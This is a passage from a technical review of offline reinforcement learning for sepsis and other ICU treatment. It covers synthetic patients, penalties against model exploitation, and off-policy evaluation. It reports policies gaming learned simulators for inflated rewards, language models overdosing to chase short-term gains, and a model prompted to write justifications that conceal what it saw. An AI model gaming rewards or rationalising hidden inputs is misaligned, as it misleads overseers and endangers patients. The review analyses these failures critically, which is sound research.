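W is the patient's characteristics, and π is the share of patients with those characteristics who receive the treatment. $\Delta_m$ is the error in their predicted average outcome, and $\Delta_\tau$ is the error in the predicted effect of treatment. If doctors treat nearly all of these patients or nearly none, π(1 − π) is close to zero, so even a large $\Delta_\tau$ hardly affects the total.

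In the example hospital, doctors treat 90 per cent of severe cases, and treatment lowers the death rate from 60 to 40 per cent. A model that misses this effect would predict a 42 per cent risk of death for every severe patient. Its error about the treatment effect is 20 percentage points, but this adds only 0.09 × 0.2², or 0.0036, to the mean squared error of its predictions. A perfect model would have an error of 0.24, so missing the effect raises the error by only 1.5 per cent.

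Xu also tested generators on simulated patients whose treatment was random, so there was no confounding. A model trained on the output of a language-model generator did well on the original data. But two standard methods applied to the same generator's synthetic patients estimated the treatment effect at 0.475 and 0.510, when the true effect was 0.418. With a GAN, the typical error was about 0.43, about as large as the true effect.

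The errors fell when Xu used the generator only for patients' characteristics and fitted a separate model for their outcomes, much as the later radiotherapy systems did. The GAN's typical error was then between 0.09 and 0.14. But the outcome model still learns from the original records, so in a real hospital it would keep their confounding.

Another of Xu's experiments tested whether synthetic patients can make up for poor coverage. Xu started with 200 patients and added synthetic ones to balance the treatments where one was rare. When a model trained only on the original 200 supplied the synthetic patients' outcomes, all four methods of estimating the treatment effect became less accurate. Xu concludes that extra patients are not enough without more information about outcomes. These experiments involve one treatment decision per patient, and errors could also compound over a longer course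 of treatment.

### A language model trained on simulated sepsis patients

A policy can also learn from trajectories that a transition model produces in response to the policy's choices. Wu and colleagues trained their sepsis policy, SepsisAgent, this way. Unlike the Health Gym's data, these simulated trajectories can include treatments that doctors did not give.

SepsisAgent is a four-billion-parameter language model trained in three stages. It first learned from about 100,000 examples with explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was given the doctors' decisions and told to justify them without revealing that it had seen them. The explanations can therefore sound medically plausible even when a decision depended on something missing from the records. SepsisAgent also learned from about 1,000 further examples how to query the transition model before prescribing.

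In the last stage, the policy treated simulated patients. It gained 15 points if the patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller rewards for changes in organ function and lactate. It also lost 10 points for breaking a treatment guideline. The table shows results for 725 real stays kept out of training. The two value estimates were made using the same general methods as in the 2018 sepsis study.

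| | Weighted records | Weighted records plus fitted value | Follows guidelines | Unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.27 | 5.06 | 94.8% | 0.54% |
| Language model before training | 7.34 | 7.79 | 78.0% | 2.75% |
| After two stages | 6.81 | 8.99 | 96.9% | 0.51% |
| After all three stages | 11.14 | 10.01 | 98.0% | 0.22% |

The value estimates use the recorded outcomes of real patients, and the fitted value comes from a separate model. The transition model used to train SepsisAgent did not produce these scores, but it still provides input to SepsisAgent before each decision. Following guidelines was also part of the training reward. The test patients came from the same database as the training patients, so both groups have the same confounding.

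The estimated values are hard to believe. In the full dataset, 33 per cent of patients died within 90 days. If survival scores 15 points and death scores minus 15, the average is about 5, which matches the clinicians' scores. On the same scale, ignoring the smaller rewards, an estimated value of 11.14 would mean that only 13 per cent of patients died. The language model also scored higher than the clinicians before any training, although it made unsafe decisions five times as often.

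Access to the transition model did not reliably help language models other than SepsisAgent. Wu and colleagues found that these models tended to pursue short-term improvements in the simulation, such as a quick rise in blood pressure. In a sample of 241 stays, medical experts confirmed overdosing in 7 to 10 per cent of stays for three general models and in 0.8 per cent for SepsisAgent.

One of the paper's examples suggests that SepsisAgent can make a similar mistake. The patient was a 76-year-old man with slightly raised lactate. SepsisAgent used the transition model to predict his condition four hours later under three amounts of fluid, all without a vasopressor.

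| | Lactate (mmol/L) | Urine over four hours (mL) | Platelets (thousand per µL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.6 | 600 | 151 |
| Low fluid | 2.3 | 56 | 59 |
| Medium fluid | 2.8 | 1,719 | 220 |
| Very high fluid | 1.3 | 679 | 181 |

These differences look like noise. A small amount of fluid could not plausibly cut the platelet count by 61 per cent in four hours while a medium amount raised it by 46 per cent. SepsisAgent chose the very high amount, citing the low predicted lactate. When the simulation applied that dose, lactate came out at 1.8 instead of the predicted 1.3. A worse result than predicted is to be expected after picking the best of several noisy predictions.

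Forty-eight hours into the simulation, the patient's blood pressure and lactate were normal, but SepsisAgent again prescribed the highest level of fluid. It ruled out acute kidney injury in its explanation, although creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, had risen from 1.1 to 1.6 milligrams per decilitre. A rise of 0.3 within 48 hours is a standard criterion for that diagnosis. The rules for flagging unsafe decisions would not have caught the prescription, because they cover too little treatment at very low blood pressure and too much vasopressor at high blood pressure, but not too much fluid. Four hours later, the simulation marked the patient as well enough to leave intensive care.

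## Which methods keep a policy from exploiting the model?

The most common remedy for model exploitation is a *pessimism penalty*, which lowers a treatment's simulated reward when the model is based on little evidence about that treatment. Researchers also shorten the rollouts, build physiology into the model, or leave some decisions to doctors.

### Where the error in a policy's value comes from

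Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for how far a simulation misjudges a policy. Let J(π) be the policy's true value and Ĵ(π) its value in the fitted transition model T̂. Then

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\hat T,\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}\,G(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

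G is how much the model overestimates the result of a single step. Suppose a patient in a certain state receives a certain dose and four hours later will be either stable, with a true survival chance of 90 per cent, or in shock, with a true chance of 50 per cent. The model predicts a 10 per cent risk of shock, but the real risk is 20 per cent. The average survival chance is then 86 per cent under the model and 82 per cent in reality, so G is 4 percentage points. If simulated patients pass through that state and receive that dose three times on average, the error adds 12 points to the policy's estimated survival, ignoring discounting.

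The formula can be derived by considering a course of treatment in which the model generates the first t steps and the patient's real dynamics generate the rest. Generating one more step with the model changes the expected value by $\gamma^{t+1}G$, averaged over the states the model has reached by then. Summing these changes over all t gives the difference in expected value between a fully simulated course and a fully real one.

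The formula counts errors only in the states and doses that the policy reaches in simulation. A model can therefore look accurate under the clinicians' policy but give a badly wrong estimate for a policy trained on it. One possible remedy is to penalize the policy for each simulated step where the model's prediction is doubtful, since the algorithm has access to its own simulated courses. However, the algorithm cannot observe G itself, which depends on how real patients respond.

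### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu and colleagues therefore replace G with an upper limit. If u(s, a) is at least as large as the model's one-step error, and c reflects how much a patient's future value can vary, then G can be no larger than c × u. The algorithm trains the policy on a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\gamma c$$

A policy's simulated value under this reward cannot exceed its true value, so training raises a guaranteed minimum for the true value instead of an estimate that may be too high.

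The learned policy also cannot be much worse than the doctors' policy. If the algorithm finds the best policy under the reduced reward, that policy's true value is at least the true value of the doctors' policy minus twice the penalty the doctors' policy would collect in simulation. For example, if doctors achieve 80 per cent survival and their policy would collect a penalty of 3 percentage points, the learned policy achieves at least 74 per cent. The doctors' penalty should be small because the model has the most data about what doctors do.

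In practice, researchers give up this guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, the general bound sets c at 100, so a one-step error of 0.02 incurs a penalty of 1.98, more than any single reward. A policy trained that way would do little except avoid uncertainty, so researchers usually choose a smaller λ by trial and error. They also have to estimate u, since nobody knows the model's true error.

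The AI Clinician's recovering surgical patient illustrates the effect a penalty can have. In her state, 148 of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment survived, as did all six who received the rare one. Suppose u for each treatment is 1/√n, where n is the number of these patients who received it.

| | Usual treatment | Rare treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 161 | 6 |
| Estimated survival | 0.92 | 1.00 |
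| u = 1/√n | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Score with λ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With λ = 0.1 the policy still picks the rare treatment, but when λ is above about 0.24 it picks the usual one. At λ = 0.5, λ/√n is the largest standard error that a survival rate estimated from n patients can have. A treatment whose patients all survived would then need at least 18 patients to beat the usual one, which is close to the cut-off of 20 in the ICU-Sepsis simulator.

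MOReL, which another group developed at the same time as MOPO, applies the same idea more crudely. It ends the simulation with a bad outcome whenever uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty is better in principle because the policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. In intensive care, that might allow a brief, unusual dose that brings a patient back to a common condition. However, a large enough predicted benefit can outweigh any gradual penalty, which a cut-off would prevent.

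### Penalties that depend on the patient's history

A litre of fluid is a common treatment for a patient who has just arrived and a rare one for a patient who has already had five litres. A penalty that considers only the current state may treat the two cases alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, adapted the method to *dynamic treatment regimes*, the statisticians' term for policies that can use a patient's whole history and follow a different rule at each decision. The reward at decision k becomes

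$$\tilde r_k(h_k,a_k)=\hat r_k(h_k,a_k)-c_k\,\Gamma_k(h_k,a_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the history of all states and treatments up to that decision, $\hat r_k$ is the reward the model predicts, and $c_k$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\Gamma_k$ corresponds to u. If the model estimated each combination of history and treatment separately, $\Gamma_k$ would shrink roughly as 1/√n, as in the table. The models in the paper share information between similar histories, so data from patients with similar histories also reduce $\Gamma_k$.

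Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Apart from the error left by incomplete training, the limit is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{best policy}}\left[\Gamma_k(h_k,a_k)\right]$$

where K is the number of decisions and the $b_k$ are weights. Only the uncertainty that real patients would meet under the best policy counts. The records therefore need not contain every treatment for every kind of patient, as older statistical methods require, but they must contain the treatments that the best policy would choose. If doctors never gave the best dose to patients like these, the guarantee promises nothing useful.

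The proof also assumes that, with high probability, $\Gamma_k$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every history and treatment at once. Zhang and colleagues show that some formulas for $\Gamma_k$ meet this condition if patient dynamics follow a linear model or a *Gaussian process*, a flexible model that assumes similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. However, nobody can confirm from hospital records that real patient dynamics follow either model.

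Even under these assumptions, long courses of treatment require a lot of data. For the linear model, the number of patients needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the number of decisions. Going from three decisions to the AI Clinician's 20 multiplies the number of patients needed by almost 2,000. A matching lower bound shows that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case if patients may respond differently at each decision.

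Zhang and colleagues tested how strong the penalty should be by simulating patients with two measurements, two possible treatments and three decisions. The simulated doctors chose the better treatment 55, 75 or 95 per cent of the time. With 200 patients and doctors who were right 75 per cent of the time, a moderate penalty (c = 50) produced better policies than either no penalty or a very large one (c = 100).

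The best penalty strength depended on how often the simulated doctors chose the right treatment. When they did so 95 per cent of the time, the data held few examples of the other treatment, and every penalty tested worked better than none, whatever the sample size. When they chose almost evenly between the two treatments, small penalties or none worked best, and large ones did harm, especially with few patients. The strength of the penalty mattered less as the number of patients grew. The doctors used only information that the algorithm also had, so the experiment tests the penalty as a remedy for poor coverage without hidden confounding.

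The researchers then applied POLAR to 16,265 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 43 variables, the usual 25 dose combinations and a reward for low SOFA scores. They trained on half of the patients, estimated the policy's value from the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Moderate penalties gave higher estimated values than no penalty. The estimate was highest at c = 20 and fell at c = 50, the best setting in the simulation.

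These results cover only the first three decisions, or 12 hours if each step lasts the usual four hours. Three decisions with 25 options each make 15,625 possible dose sequences, so there is about one patient per sequence, and only half of the patients were available for training. The model's predictions therefore rely on the assumption that patients with similar histories respond similarly. Zhang and colleagues also point out that POLAR, like the doctors, used more vasopressor in later decisions. This is reassuring but only weak evidence of good treatment, because the penalty favours doses that doctors often gave.

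### Lowering the value of unfamiliar doses

Some methods discourage unfamiliar doses without estimating u. Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, used this approach for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding if the dose is too high. They fitted an ensemble of transition models to MIMIC-III and ran rollouts from recorded patient states. While learning the value Q of each dose, the algorithm also tries to keep the following quantity low:

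$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a particular state and dose make up 3 per cent of the steps in the rollouts but only 0.4 per cent of those in the records. Training then pushes the value of that dose down. If the records contain it more often than the rollouts do, its value goes up.

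Lim and Lee also had the algorithm learn the reward from doctors' decisions, because doctors consider more than the one blood test normally used to adjust heparin. They report that the policy improved both the learned reward and the results of that blood test. The improvement in learned reward is weak evidence that the policy is better than the doctors, since that reward is highest for what doctors already do.

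### How to measure the model's uncertainty

Most methods estimate u from an ensemble, usually of neural networks that each predict both the next state and how much it is likely to vary. There are several ways to turn these predictions into one number. The original MOPO uses the largest variation that any network predicts. MOReL uses the largest disagreement between any two networks. The *ensemble standard deviation* combines the average predicted variation with the disagreement between networks. (Leaving dropout on during prediction is another option, with the weaknesses described earlier.)

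Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared these measures on simulated robots, for which they could calculate the model's true error. In the first test, they trained the models on data from one policy and checked them on data from others. In the second, they trained policies with no penalty, picked the five whose results the model overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the true simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error, where 1 means the measure ranks all the errors correctly.

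| Measure of uncertainty | Running robot, other policies | Running robot, exploiting policies | Hopping robot, other policies | Hopping robot, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
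| One network against the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best throughout, though the first three measures were close. The last two, which compare the networks' whole probability distributions, were nearly useless on the running robot. On that robot, every measure was worse at detecting errors when the policy was exploiting the model, which is when a penalty matters most. There was no such drop on the hopping robot.

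Lu and colleagues also found that the better uncertainty measures track the model's error more closely than they track distance from the data. They can indicate high certainty for states far from any in the records. This is useful if the model is accurate for those states. A simulator can confirm that for a robot, but there is no such check for patients.

The ranking may not carry over to medicine for another reason. These simulated robots respond the same way every time, so high predicted variation mostly reflects what the network has failed to learn, but patients with the same recorded state respond differently. A penalty based on predicted variation would discourage treatments with unpredictable results even when thousands of patients had received them. This is likely to happen in the sickest patients. Disagreement between networks suits a clinical policy better because it can shrink as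 evidence accumulates.

Instead of subtracting u, an algorithm can value each dose by the ensemble's lowest prediction, but this tends to make policies too cautious. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) instead averages several of the lowest predictions, giving the most weight to the lowest. Suppose five models predict survival rates of 90, 88, 85, 80 and 60 per cent for a dose. The plain average is 81 per cent and the worst case is 60. A weighted average of the three lowest predictions might be 69 per cent. A researcher can adjust the caution smoothly between the plain average and the worst case, and the method reached state-of-the-art results on standard control benchmarks.

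### A robot that walked only in simulation

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested what happens when the penalty is too small or too large. They fitted an ensemble of five networks to data from a four-legged robot whose controller already made it walk well. In rollouts, the networks' disagreement rose with the true prediction error. The researchers then trained policies inside the model with different values of λ and tested them on the robot's real dynamics.

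| Penalty | In the learned model | On the real dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| λ of 0.5 or less | High reward | Collisions, or failure to walk at all |
| λ = 1 | Steadily rising reward | Effective walking |
| λ of 2 or more | Little exploration | Standing still or making small movements |

With a weak penalty, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed on the real dynamics. The simulated reward alone would not have revealed this failure. Li and colleagues identified λ = 1 as the right setting by testing the policies on the real dynamics, and they say that the penalty may need tuning again for each task. A sepsis researcher would have to choose λ without that test, and could not reuse a value from another study, because λ depends on the units of the reward and of u.

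The robot was also an easier case than a patient. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained a walking policy on about an hour of data (180,000 steps) from a real robot. The AI Clinician's data had more steps, about 290,000, but those sepsis records came from thousands of people who differed in ways nobody measured, whereas all the robot data came from one machine. The robot's controller also chose movements from sensor readings and commands that the researchers had, so there was little room for confounding by indication.

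### Short rollouts from recorded states

Keeping every rollout short and starting it from a real patient's recorded state gives the model's errors less time to compound. In the earlier example of an unstable patient, with L = 1.1 and a one-step error of 1 mmHg, the largest possible error is 57 mmHg after 20 steps but 6 mmHg after five steps. If rollouts start from many points in each stay, the policy still trains on late stages of the illness.

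The algorithm must then estimate what happens after the rollout ends, and that estimate may be too high, as in the edge-of-reach problem. This may help explain why Lu and colleagues found that much longer rollouts, combined with a larger penalty, usually improved results on simulated robots.

The latent world model medDreamer trains its policy in two phases. In the first, the policy learns mainly from real hospital stays, with some simulated steps mixed in. In the second, it learns only from simulated rollouts that start from recorded states partway through a stay. The first phase is meant to keep the policy close to real care before the second lets it explore.

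Its developers varied the ratio of simulated steps to all steps in the first phase. The estimated value on sepsis records was 4.63 for a version with no simulated steps, 4.75 at a setting of 10, 4.31 at 30 and 4.45 at 50. A little simulation appeared to help slightly and more appeared to do harm, but the differences may be due to chance. The four estimates had effective sample sizes of only about 18 to 23, and if that counts patients, differences this small are very weak evidence that the ratio matters.

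The second phase greatly increased the simulated reward in rollouts of 50 steps. But this may not mean better treatment, because the same learned model produced both the patients' responses and the rewards, and the robot policies that fell over had also earned high rewards in their model. The main reported result is an estimated sepsis mortality about 21 per cent lower, in relative terms, than under the doctors. The reliability of that figure depends on the method used to estimate mortality from records of patients who were treated differently.

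### Using physiology and deferring to doctors

Researchers can also use knowledge from outside the records to rule out some errors. The radiotherapy models, for instance, require the chance of tumour control to rise with dose. Nanayakkara and colleagues built the mechanics of the heart and blood vessels into their sepsis model. Blood pressure is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the vessels, so if a vasopressor raises resistance by 20 per cent and output stays the same, a pressure of 65 mmHg should rise to about 78.

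Such a rule would have exposed one fault in the AI Clinician's simulations, in which the surgical patient's blood pressure barely changed after a vasopressor. It would not have shown whether she needed the drug. Physiology constrains predictions of short-term responses much better than predictions of survival, and a drug that raises blood pressure can still harm the patient.

Rules can also apply to the policy, as with the penalties for hazardous doses in the retrained AI Clinician. Such rules protect only against dangers that someone has listed.

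Doctors can also make the decisions wherever the model is unreliable, as with the sepsis policy that used learned doses only for patients of medium severity. An uncertainty estimate allows a finer rule, where the policy recommends a dose only if u is below a set limit.

Deferring solves a problem that a penalty cannot. When a patient has a rare combination of illnesses, the model may be equally uncertain about every dose. The penalty then lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the policy still recommends whichever dose looks best by chance. A policy can learn in simulation to steer patients away from such states, but it cannot control the state in which a patient arrives. A system that defers would give no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor, who may have information that the database lacks.

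### When every model in the ensemble is wrong

A penalty protects against errors caused by too little data, but it gives almost no protection against confounding by indication, which biases every model in the ensemble in the same way.

Suppose a researcher fits an ensemble to random resamples of the example hospital's 1,000 patients, with severity missing from the database. In the records, 36.2 per cent of treated patients died, compared with 9.6 per cent of untreated ones, although treatment saves lives. The predicted death rates would vary between models by only about 2 percentage points for treated patients and 1.3 for untreated ones, so nearly every model would wrongly predict that treatment increases deaths.

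If the hospital treated nobody, 32 per cent of patients would die. The prediction for withholding treatment is therefore wrong by more than 22 points, while the ensemble's disagreement suggests an error of about 1.3 points. A larger λ makes the problem worse, because the models disagree more about treated patients and the penalty is therefore larger for treatment.

Unrecorded confounders violate the assumption behind each guarantee. MOPO requires u to be at least as large as the true error. POLAR requires the same of Γ, but its formulas derive Γ from the randomness of a finite sample. Lin and colleagues' bound requires the ensemble to contain the true model. They consider this easy to satisfy with good coverage and accurate training, but a model that omits severity can predict the records accurately and still be wrong about the effects of treatment. To account for confounding, a researcher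 would have to increase u using outside knowledge of what the records leave out.

A very strong penalty leaves little reason to train a policy. As λ grows, the predicted benefit of a dose matters less, until the policy picks the dose with the smallest u, which is usually the one doctors gave most often.

The result can even be worse than current practice. In the surgical patient's state, doctors gave their most frequent treatment in only 161 of 632 cases, while a fully pessimistic policy would give it in all 632. If doctors had good reasons for choosing differently in the other 471 cases, such as signs that nobody recorded, those patients would lose the benefit of that judgement.

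### The case for penalties

Yu and colleagues argue that a policy should be allowed to depart from recorded behaviour, because that behaviour is usually not the best possible and a method that only imitates it cannot improve on it. A penalty allows a departure when the expected gain is larger than the risk. A cautious policy that stays close to the data could also be useful. Doctors often give different doses to patients who look alike in the records, and choosing more consistently among those doses could help if some of them are better.

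Confounding also affects model-free policies trained on the same records and ordinary comparisons of treated and untreated patients, so it is not a fault of penalties. But it makes low uncertainty a poor reason to trust a clinical policy, since the models in an ensemble can agree closely on a harmful recommendation.

The experiments with known answers still favour some penalty over none when data are scarce and doctors' choices are one-sided, as in most clinical datasets. They also show that the right penalty strength varies between problems. The robot researchers found the right strength by watching whether the robot walked or fell, but the equivalent test in intensive care would put patients at risk.

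## How can anyone tell whether such a policy would help patients?

Before trying a new policy on patients, researchers estimate its effect from the records of patients whose doctors chose treatments without it, a method called *off-policy evaluation*. These estimates are often too imprecise to tell a good policy from a harmful one.

### Scoring a policy in its own model

The easiest check is to run the policy in the transition model it was trained on and report how many simulated patients survive. This is circular, because any model errors that the policy learned to exploit in training will raise its score again.

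Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how far such scores can stray. They trained sepsis policies on 50 random splits of 19,275 intensive-care patients, with a reward of 100 for survival, minus 100 for death, and a discount factor of 0.95. An average stay lasted 13 steps, so a policy with mortality m has a value of roughly

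$$V\approx 0.95^{13}\times 100\,(1-2m)$$

At the recorded mortality of 21 per cent, this gives about 30, which agrees with the estimates for the clinicians' policy. If nobody died, it would give 51. The model's estimates for the learned policy reached 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care after about seven steps.

Scoring the policy in a second model, fitted to different patients, removes some of the inflation in its estimated value, because training did not fit the policy to that model's errors. But if the same doctors treated those patients, the second model has the same confounding. The second model may also be too crude to rank policies, as in the 2018 sepsis study, where a fitted model gave five policies almost the same value.

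### Reweighting real patients

*Importance sampling* uses the outcomes of real patients and gives more weight to those whose recorded treatment the new policy would also have chosen. The weight of patient n is

$$w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π is the new policy, $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy, and the product runs over every step of the stay. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the outcomes $R_n$:

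$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

Importance sampling can estimate what the death rate would have been if the earlier hospital, with its 500 mild and 500 severe cases, had treated nobody. Every treated patient gets a weight of zero. Doctors left 90 per cent of mild patients untreated, so each of those 450 gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11. They left only 10 per cent of severe patients untreated, so each of those 50 gets a weight of 10. Among the untreated, 18 mild and 30 severe patients died, so the weighted death rate is (18 × 1.11 + 30 × 10)/1,000, or 32 per cent, which is correct. Importance sampling corrects only for recorded differences between patients, so if the database omits severity, all the untreated patients get the same weight and the estimate falls to 9.6 per cent.

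Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

In this example, the 500 untreated patients are worth about 180, because 50 of them carry half the weight.

### How a long stay uses up the patients

The loss is far worse over a course of treatment, because the weights from each step are multiplied together. Suppose a database holds 1,000 patients, half with stays of three steps and half with stays of ten. The new policy always picks the same dose, and doctors chose that dose 60 per cent of the time at every step.

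| | Three-step stays | Ten-step stays |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the database | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that doctors agreed with the policy throughout | 22% | 0.6% |
| Patients with any weight | 108 | 3 |
| Weight of each | 4.6 | 165 |
| Share of the total weight | 50% | 50% |

Three patients account for half of the estimate. If one of them had died instead of surviving, the policy's estimated mortality would be 17 percentage points higher. The effective sample size is about 12, although the database contains 1,000 patients. With stays of 20 steps, only one patient in 27,000 would have received treatment that matched the policy at every step.

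The researcher also has to estimate the clinicians' policy, and small errors in that estimate multiply too. If the estimated rate of agreement were 50 per cent instead of 60, the weight for a ten-step stay would be 1,024 instead of 165.

In the study by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight under the learned policy. These patients were also unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 steps. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most frequent dose matched only 167 patients. If 25 equally weighted patients have a mortality of about 21 per cent, the margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points in either direction, much larger than any benefit a new dosing policy is likely to bring. The estimate that medDreamer would cut sepsis mortality by about 21 per cent calls for the same caution, because comparisons between versions of that system had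 effective samples of around 20.

Researchers can reduce the random variation by combining the weights with a fitted model of value to produce a *doubly robust* estimate. The fitted model supplies estimates where patient data are missing, but it also reintroduces the model's tendency to overestimate the policy's value. The learned policy in the 2018 study appeared better than the doctors with this method, but its advantage could not be distinguished from random variation when the weights were used alone.

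Pei and colleagues evaluated several sepsis policies on 500 patients left out of training. For a policy of random dosing, the doubly robust estimate was negative, but the estimate from a fitted model was positive. Only their own language-model policy beat the doctors on both estimates, with a doubly robust advantage of 0.214 (95 per cent interval 0.091 to 0.300). They caution that the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the doctors' practice.

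Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors do, or that allow several doses in each state instead of one. Both approaches give more patients some weight in the evaluation, but they also mean that the records can only be used to test whether a modest change in practice would help.

### Two shortcuts that illness severity can fake

Because importance sampling is so noisy, some researchers instead estimate a new policy's death rate from a curve of death rate against predicted return. To draw the curve, they group recorded patients by the return the model predicts for the doses they received, and plot the death rate in each group. The death rate usually falls as predicted return rises. They then take the average return the model predicts for the new policy and read the matching death rate off the curve.

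A model can produce such a curve even if it contains no information about the effects of treatment. In the example hospital, 42 per cent of severe patients died and 3.8 per cent of mild ones. If survival scores 100 and death minus 100, a model based only on severity predicts an average return of 16 for the severe group and 92 for the mild group, so the curve slopes in the expected direction. The whole hospital has an average return of 54 and a mortality of 22.9 per cent. Now suppose the search for a policy inflates the predicted return by 20 points, to 74, without changing any patient's outcome. The curve gives a mortality of 13 per cent at that return, so the model's error makes the policy appear to save about ten patients in every hundred.

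The other shortcut compares patients by how closely their doctors' treatment matched the policy. For instance, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that mortality was mostly lower where the doctors' treatment differed little from the model's. A graph of deaths against the difference in dose typically forms a U with its lowest point at zero difference.

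In the example hospital, a policy of treating nobody would pass this test. Doctors agreed with it for 500 patients, of whom 9.6 per cent died, and disagreed for the other 500, of whom 36.2 per cent died. Yet adopting it would raise deaths from 229 to 320. A policy of treating everyone would appear dangerous on the same test, although it would lower deaths to 210.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same thing in real records. The curves for their learned policy, random dosing and no treatment were all U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Confounding by indication is enough to make deaths rise with distance from a dose of zero. Most treated patients also receive doses far below the largest, so all but the top of the usual five dose levels lie close to zero on the graph. This helps make the learned policy's curve nearly identical to the no-treatment curve.

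### The policy of giving no drugs

The original AI Clinician paper compared its policy with one that never gives fluid or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a figure in the original paper shows this second policy scoring higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the system. They wrote that the result "does not pass the smell test". If the evaluation favours withholding both treatments from septic patients, the AI Clinician's score is hard to trust.

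Such a score can arise even when the database records severity. Suppose doctors at the example hospital had treated all 500 severe patients. The only untreated patients would then be 450 mild ones, of whom 18 died. Importance sampling would estimate the mortality of the no-treatment policy at 4 per cent, because dividing by the total weight makes these mild patients represent the entire hospital. Reweighting cannot correct the estimate, because the data contain no untreated severe patients.

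Gottesman and colleagues had already found that the no-treatment policy seemed to outperform all others under one version of importance sampling, and gave this explanation. Three of the AI Clinician's developers worked on that study.

Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could benefit in a similar way. Some patients die despite good care. Their deaths lower the clinicians' score, but don't count in the new policy's score if it would have chosen a different dose at any step. A policy can therefore raise its score by choosing different doses from the clinicians in difficult cases. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Its estimated value corresponded to a mortality of about 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the data. For one patient, however, it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

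In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, and said it therefore shouldn't be compared with the other scores. They denied that the AI Clinician had the same advantage. It recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, and they argued that a strong bias towards untreated patients would have led it to recommend no drugs. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and a small part of the data, and that one patient's chart proves little.

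The objections to the rebuilt system are fair, but the argument about vasopressors depends on confusing training with evaluation. The AI Clinician's doses came from policy iteration on its transition table. Importance sampling was used afterwards to score the 500 versions and choose between them. If a policy prescribes a lot of vasopressor, its score can still depend on a few unusual patients whose doctors happened to do the same.

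*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) found signs of this. The study grouped patients around typical cases and repeated the evaluation 100 times. The AI Clinician and the no-drug policy both appeared better than the doctors. But in a relatively healthy group, the AI Clinician recommended more fluid than doctors usually gave, so the few patients who had received that much got very large weights. In two other groups, it recommended moderate fluid with a low-dose vasopressor, which no doctor had given, so the records contain no evidence about that choice, however the researcher sets the weights.

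The dispute was part of a wider problem. In a 2024 position paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, Luo, Pan and colleagues reported experiments on sepsis records. They found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation method and the design of the states and rewards, and that random dosing sometimes scored better than reinforcement learning. They called for every study to include simple baselines, the kind of comparison that revealed the no-drug result.

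### Benchmarks where the answer is known

In a simulator, researchers can apply a policy to every patient and measure the outcomes. They can use these results to evaluate the policy and to check the methods that estimate its value from records.

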